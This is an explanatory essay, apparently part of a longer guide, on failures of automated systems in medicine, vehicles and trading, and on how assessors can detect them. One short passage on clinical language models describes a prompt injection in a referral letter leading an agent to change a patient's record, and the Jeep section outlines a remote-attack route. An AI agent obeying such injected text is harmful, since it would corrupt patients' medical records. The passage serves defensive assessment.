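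In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for edits only at the start of that period. She finished the edit after the check but before the magnets were set, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose had been too low. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later.

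A different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only values up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment.

There were six known overdoses on only 11 machines. Three patients died from complications, one of whom already had terminal cancer.

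### AECL's response to the reports

After the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it couldn't. AECL blamed the second overdose, in Ontario, on a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It then told hospitals that its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In January 1986, the Yakima hospital reported an earlier injury. AECL had known about the Ontario patient for six months, but it answered that the machine could not have caused the Yakima injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

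Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the first bug in April 1986, after a second patient there received an overdose. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

As a first remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter didn't explain the defect or the danger. After the last overdose, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until it had made further changes, including a circuit that could shut off the beam without the software.

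A physicist in Chicago later found the Tyler bug in the Therac-20 as well. It had blown fuses whenever new students practised on the machine, but the independent circuits kept the beam off. An assessor of the Therac-25 could therefore have found the main danger without finding either bug, by asking what would stop the beam if the software was wrong. An overdose took less than a second, so an operator could not have stopped it. Hardware backups don't guarantee safety either, because software often controls them, as Leveson pointed out 30 years later in *The Therac-25*.

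### A pacemaker update that needed a clinic visit

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. The firm had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation, The Washington Times (2017) reported. A year later, under its new owner Abbott, St. Jude released a correction for its pacemakers.

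The flaw let someone with commercially available equipment send commands to a pacemaker by radio, drain its battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. It affected 465,000 patients in the United States, and *Adoption of Blockchain in Health Care* reports another 280,000 elsewhere. But an attacker had to be near each patient, so one person could not have attacked them all at once. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), which reprints the FDA's notice, reports no known harm.

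The update made the pacemaker require authorisation from any device trying to communicate with it. Installing the update took about three minutes, but the patient had to visit a clinic, and the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode during the installation. Experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.023% of devices would lose their settings and 0.003% would stop working completely, or about 107 and 14 devices if all 465,000 American patients had the update.

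These numbers are small, but an assessor can compare them with the risk of an attack. If a dead pacemaker and a harmful attack were equally bad, the update would be worthwhile only for a patient whose chance of such an attack was above about 1 in 33,000. The real threshold was probably lower, because a clinic can respond immediately when a device fails during an update. Nobody knew how likely an attack was. I think the FDA was right to advise against removing the pacemakers and to tell doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit.

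*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next visit, with no pacing failures. Most of the others presumably kept a known flaw for longer. An attack that drained one of their batteries might have been hard to recognise, since an ordinary defect can do the same. St. Jude had recalled other heart devices for such a defect in October 2016.

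### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software many American hospitals use, released a machine-learning model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model could not treat anyone, so the main dangers were that staff would trust it when it gave no alert or waste time on false alarms.

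In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model that compared its scores with patient records from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

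A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan result was 0.63, a figure that *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also cites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

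Hospitals had not noticed the model's poor performance because no single case looked like a malfunction. Doctors and nurses recognise many cases of sepsis themselves, so when the alarm stayed silent, they treated the patient anyway. When it went off for someone without sepsis, they dismissed it, as they do many other alarms. Detecting the pattern required comparing thousands of scores with diagnoses, and hospitals commonly adopted such tools without doing this. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after they had spotted the problem, which makes a model look better than it is.

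### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. By industry estimates, such programs were applied to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the program's scores and the records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care if their scores were in the top 3%.

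Black patients at that cut-off had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers calculated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input. It had learned to predict the cost of each patient's care, which its developers treated as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore rated their need as lower.

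A hospital that checked the predictions against its bills would have found them accurate for both racial groups. It had to compare patients' health with their scores within each group to find the fault. Patients were unlikely to complain, because those who were never offered a place might not have known the programme existed.

This was partly an old kind of error. Leveson and Turner noted that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, which describe what the software should do, rather than in the code. A programmer who hand-wrote a formula to predict future cost could have caused the same unfairness.

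### What changed after the two studies

Obermeyer's team reported its findings to the program's maker, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The two then developed a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a test, this version reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. This is an advantage of a shared model over thousands of separate administrators, who might have had similar prejudices that nobody could have measured in one study or corrected with one change.

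Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the measure described above, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% under the first version.

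The researchers could compare the versions directly because the hospitals kept the old one running silently while staff saw only the new one's alarms. Running a model silently lets a hospital test it on real patients without exposing them to its mistakes. The Therac-25 had no equivalent, and its maker told users that the computer didn't have enough memory to keep a log that might help them diagnose faults.

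The new version still needs local testing. The score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there. The study measured the model's accuracy but did not test whether its alarms saved lives.

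As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Neither the sepsis model nor the care-allocation program had gone through FDA clearance. The agency has cleared 1,357 other AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Manufacturers obtained nearly all of these clearances by showing that the device was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. AECL used the same kind of procedure for the Therac-25.

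*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the same process. The most common cause, a wrong diagnosis or measurement, accounted for 109 recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors including the device's age and medical specialty.

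Many of these 182 recalls may have had nothing to do with a learned model. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner recalled for a faulty cable counts as a recalled AI device if it also contains a learned model. But a maker may correct a model through an ordinary software update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count those corrections.

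The evidence linking clinical testing to fewer recalls is also weak. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one, but after adjusting for other differences, the estimated effect was much smaller and quite uncertain. A better reason to want clinical studies is to find out whether a device helps patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of such studies for only half of the devices it covered, and 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

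### Why an adverse-event report can't show most model errors

When a device may have harmed a patient, the maker or hospital reports it to the FDA, which publishes the report in a database called MAUDE. Under-reporting is an old problem. In 1989 an official told Congress that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Reports of security flaws could also be slow to appear. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* describes one, about a defibrillator, that took nine months to reach the database.

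*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two thirds concerned just two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar. Their makers may have been more careful about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device, so the counts don't show that these were the worst products. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two were classed as deaths, but neither report indicated that the device was to blame.

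More complete forms would not solve the main problem, because MAUDE collects reports about individual events and some faults in a model appear only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for a patient who turns out not to have it. That may not be an error, since one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if the model gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly wrong. A hospital that wants to find such faults has to check enough cases itself, as the earlier sample-size calculations show.

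Doctors who find a model useless may also ignore it without filing a report. Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a model's training data or the conditions in which people use it, and check for differences between groups of patients. These reports and checks would be more likely than MAUDE to reveal a problem like the one Obermeyer's team found. Few makers publish such checks. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported assessment of bias for 91.3% of the devices it covered.

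### Language models in clinics

Hospitals now also use language models, mostly for paperwork. Tools such as Microsoft's Dragon Copilot listen to an appointment and draft the notes, referral letters and updates to the patient's record. A doctor is supposed to check each draft, but a note that leaves out an allergy can look as complete as a correct one. Once the note is in the record, other doctors may rely on it, and automation bias makes the omission easier to miss.

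There is some good evidence of benefit, though it comes from older models. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with a language model that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in whether patients later said they felt better. Language models may also improve older tools. *Transforming sepsis management* describes an early pilot that added a language model to a sepsis alarm and caught about 70% of cases, but the pilot was small and did not establish how robust the model was.

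Evidence from 2026 is more about people's worries than measured harm. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,514 posts about the risks of healthcare AI from medical communities on Reddit. The most common subjects were human oversight, in about 32% of posts, and safety, in just under 30%. Only 0.24% were about the security of AI agents and automated workflows, perhaps because such attacks are rare in hospitals or because the people posting would not notice one. An assessor should still check for them, because if an agent reads referral letters and can update medical records, a prompt injection in a letter could change a patient's record.

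### The three generations compared

| | Therac-25 | St. Jude pacemakers | Sepsis and care-allocation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 11 machines, one patient at a time | 465,000 US patients, but an attacker had to be near each one | Hundreds of hospitals for sepsis; millions of patients for care allocation |
| Autonomy | Software could fire a dangerous beam with no independent check | Paced the heart without anyone's approval | Sepsis model only raised alarms; the other selected some patients automatically |
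| Time to harm | Less than a second | Potentially seconds for wrong pacing, longer for a drained battery | Hours for sepsis, months or years for missed care |
| How people noticed | Patients felt burns, but the maker denied the cause | Security researchers looked for flaws | Researchers compared scores with health records |
| Repair | Software fixes and hardware interlocks, about two years after the first overdose | Three-minute update at a clinic, a year after publication | New versions, though many hospitals kept the old sepsis model |

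## Worked case: road vehicles

Modern conventional cars and driverless cars are both connected devices, but learned models do much of the driving in a driverless car. An assessor can ask the same questions about both.

Anandayuvaraj and Davis (2022), in *Reflecting on Recurring Failures in IoT Development*, studied news reports of 22 failures in connected products, eight of them in cars. Three of the cars had security flaws that let outsiders reach critical controls. The other five were partly automated, and each crashed fatally after failing to recognise a vehicle or barrier. At least four of those five also did too little to check that the driver was paying attention. The sample is small and depends on what journalists chose to cover, but the cases below fall into much the same two groups.

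### The Jeep that two researchers controlled remotely

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could control a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They disabled the accelerator while a Wired journalist was driving on a motorway near St. Louis, and later disabled the brakes in a car park.

The researchers got in through Uconnect, the entertainment system, which used Sprint's mobile network. Fiat Chrysler, the car's maker, had unintentionally left a communications port open. Uconnect's main computer couldn't operate the brakes, but it was connected to a chip that could send messages on the car's internal network. The chip accepted new software without checking where it came from, so they installed their own version. They then sent messages that the brake and engine computers acted on.

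An attacker could do harm within seconds and didn't have to be near the car, unlike someone attacking a St. Jude pacemaker. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners would have found an attack hard to recognise. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a summary from the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes 30 reports of thefts or faults that owners thought hackers might have caused. Owners made 26 of these reports, mostly about things like the radio or air conditioning, after Wired published its article. NHTSA did not confirm hacking in any of the 30 cases.

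To fix the flaw, Sprint blocked the port on its network, which protected cars without any action by their owners. Fiat Chrysler also wrote a software update and mailed it to owners on a USB stick (Autoblog, 2015), which they had to plug into the car. The update was still necessary because, according to the recall notice quoted by The Register (2015), Sprint's block might not have reached every vehicle and did not cover other routes of attack.

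This was an ordinary software flaw with unusual consequences. The CERT Coordination Center, which catalogues software flaws, published a vulnerability note on it, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). Engineers could identify the open port, close it and check that it was closed. After that, no message could get through the port, regardless of its content.

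### Tesla's Autopilot and inattentive drivers

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In a driverless service, passengers do none of the driving. The two need separate assessments because a driver-assistance system can fail when the person doesn't watch the road or take over.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there, over Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive or stop them misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out an update over the internet. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and could suspend a driver from using Autosteer for repeatedly ignoring them.

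NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most drivers in the crashes the agency analysed did not brake or steer in time to avoid the hazard.

The update reached cars much faster than a USB stick sent by post would have, but its speed didn't guarantee that it worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation after further crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The protection therefore depended partly on the choices of the people it was meant to protect, as it does with the approval setting in Claude for Chrome.

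### How long people take to take over

Researchers measure takeover time by putting someone in an automated car or simulator, giving a warning and timing the response. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in that time. People took longer if they were holding a phone and less time if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. The average may therefore understate the time drivers need in a real emergency, which is often their first.

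Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to do so when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Drivers also may not drive well as soon as they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

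A warning five seconds before a collision would therefore give the average driver enough time to respond, but many others would need longer, so it fails the comparison of response time with time to harm. The driver may also get no warning, because a system that hasn't recognised a parked fire engine can't warn anyone about it. The driver then has to notice the danger alone, after perhaps an hour of the car driving correctly.

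### The Cruise car that pulled over

Removing the driver avoids this problem, but the car's software then has to control what the car does after something goes wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over to clear the road. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

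Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions. Here, the car misjudged the situation and pulled over without anyone's approval, causing a second accident within seconds. An assessor should therefore list what a car does automatically after a failure, as well as what it does in normal driving.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay in place after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a company that tested its cars for 5 million miles would have only a 5% to 39% chance of seeing at least one.

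The car had recorded the incident, but Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Cruise also lost its California permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### One software release in 3,067 Waymo cars

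Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In December 2025 it recalled the software in all 3,067 of its driverless cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. American drivers generally must wait while a school bus flashes its red lights, since children may be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature for keeping out of the way had not caused this before that release.

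The report estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A bad batch of brake parts usually ends up in only some cars, but these cars all had the same software, so any of them could make the same mistake in the same situation. A human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses endangers people on one route, but this error could occur wherever Waymo's cars met a school bus.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. The company updated every car between 5 and 17 November, about eight weeks after the first known incident. Because it owned all the cars, it didn't have to notify owners or wait for them to visit a garage. The report links 12 traffic citations to the defect but no collisions.

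A shared update channel is also a security risk, because an attacker who gained control of it could send a harmful change to the whole fleet. An assessor of a driverless service therefore still has to ask the questions raised by the Jeep case.

### Why the school-bus fix was not enough

The schools in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the school district documented. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that five of them came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

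One later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, the assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed it. The December recall addressed what caused the car to drive on without human input, so it could not correct a wrong answer from a person.

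In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging because the period includes part of a new school year, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

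A driving system can also behave correctly in every situation its developer tests and still fail in a slightly different one. A school bus might be ahead of the car or facing it, on a narrow street or a five-lane road, in low sun or half hidden by a lorry. Just six such features with three possible values each would give 729 combinations (3^6). Engineers can replay recorded encounters and simulate others, but nobody can list every combination in advance.

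Waymo had similar trouble with closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons why a car might enter one. The car might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or not recognise the construction zone. Correcting one error would not necessarily help with the other.

The incidents also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 happening on two days. The Washington Times (2026) lists one in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. It began installing a fix on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and later resumed the service.

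On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on a freeway near Burlingame, without causing injuries or collisions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, saying the problem had recurred despite corrective action (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The November incidents show that the overall remedy was incomplete, but not which part of it failed, because the public evidence doesn't establish whether they had the same cause as the earlier ones.

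The operator of a driverless fleet can also keep its cars away from situations they can't handle. Waymo restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It had also added restrictions in the spring, because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to an NHTSA letter. A restriction like this can be more dependable than a change to the model because the car doesn't have to judge the situation correctly, but customers lose part of the service.

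### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests arrived so fast that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

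Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait five minutes for an answer. Staffing that is sufficient on a normal day can therefore be too low when an event causes many cars to need help at the same time.

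Waymo paused the service and then updated the fleet with more information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also gives the cars more autonomy. Whether that makes them safer depends on how often the remote workers were preventing mistakes. The workers' answers can also be wrong, as the January school-bus incident showed.

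Faster confirmations don't help when the road is blocked. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after fireworks in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor then asked the state for stricter standards during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

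California had already approved new rules in April. Operators must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Those deadlines are useful while the cars can move, but an assessor should also ask how the operator would remove 50 cars that had stopped working.

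### Crash rates compared with human drivers

On the available evidence, Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparisons differ in how much driving they cover and what they count.

| Comparison | Driving covered | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million driverless miles on city streets, to January 2025 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for unreported ones | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries; 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians |
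| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million driverless miles | Insurance claims from more than 200 billion miles | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo's figures in November 2026 | Miles without a human driver | Human-driven vehicles | 95% fewer serious crashes; 82% fewer injury crashes |

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the latest figures, but no mileage or method for them. The 2025 study is easier to judge. It adjusted the human crash rate for where Waymo drives, because a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. It also allowed for the many minor human crashes that never reach the police, since Waymo has to report its own.

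Waymo took part in the first two studies, but Swiss Re, an insurer, has its own reasons to estimate crash risk accurately. The human baselines include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would probably do better than the baseline. Neither Waymo's involvement nor the choice of baseline is likely to account for differences this large.

The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are so rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the rule of three described earlier, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. If a major software release changes how the cars drive, miles driven before the release are weaker evidence of how safe the cars are now.

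Tesla's figures are much harder to compare. In 2025 it reported about one crash per 6.4 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with a US average of one per 700,000 miles. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The Autopilot figure also reflects both the car's and the driver's performance, because the driver is supposed to take over when Autopilot can't handle a situation.

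A low crash rate can also coexist with failures that affect many cars at once. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into problems such as disruption to emergency services. A car that blocks a fire engine, passes a school bus or drives into a construction zone does not add to the crash rate unless there is a collision.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given day, independently of one another. About ten will get stuck on an average day, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars share a fault that affects all of them on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten a day, but no cars get stuck on 99 of those days and all 1,000 stop at once on the other. A tow-truck company could cope with ten stuck cars a day, but 1,000 at once could close a city's roads. A city that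 licenses such a fleet therefore needs to know the largest number of cars that have stopped at the same time, as well as how often they crash.

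## Worked case: trading and lending

Financial firms automated much of their trading long before language models existed. Two accidents involving hand-written rules show how little time people have to step in.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Staff of the US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

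At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program whose only instruction was to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the company's previous sale of this size had taken more than five hours.

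The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much. They bought the first contracts and soon sold them on, often to each other. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new investor wants to buy. In 14 seconds just before the halt, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

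By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. A control at the futures exchange, CME, then stopped trading for five seconds. This broke the loop and gave buyers time to place orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The pause covered only futures. Many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares because prices had moved too far, so some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

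People still disagree about the cause. CME Group (2010) replied that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. Their share of volume during the 20 minutes in which the orders were placed is a better measure, and CME put that at less than 9%. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders had behaved as they did on the three previous days and had not caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but people dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

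None of these explanations requires a bug. The fund company's program followed its instructions, so testing it in isolation would have revealed nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

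The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 a technician at Knight installed a new version of its trading software on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new version reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. When orders with that switch arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

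Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8.01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff generally didn't read. After the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

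Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code was still on those servers, so they started malfunctioning in the same way.

The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the accident. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by more than 10%, so other investors gained or lost too. But the failure didn't spread to other firms. A group of investors put $400 million into Knight within a week, and Knight's shareholders bore most of the damage.

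### Would AI traders all sell together?

Similar trading rules caused losses before traders used language models. In August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by statistical rules lost heavily within days, while the overall market moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one large fund had probably sold quickly, pushing down the prices of shares that funds with similar rules also held and forcing some of those funds to sell too.

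Language models could make this more common if many firms rely on the same few models, but there is little sign of it yet. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, reviewed the field in June. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) found little evidence of generative AI trading with full autonomy, but firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

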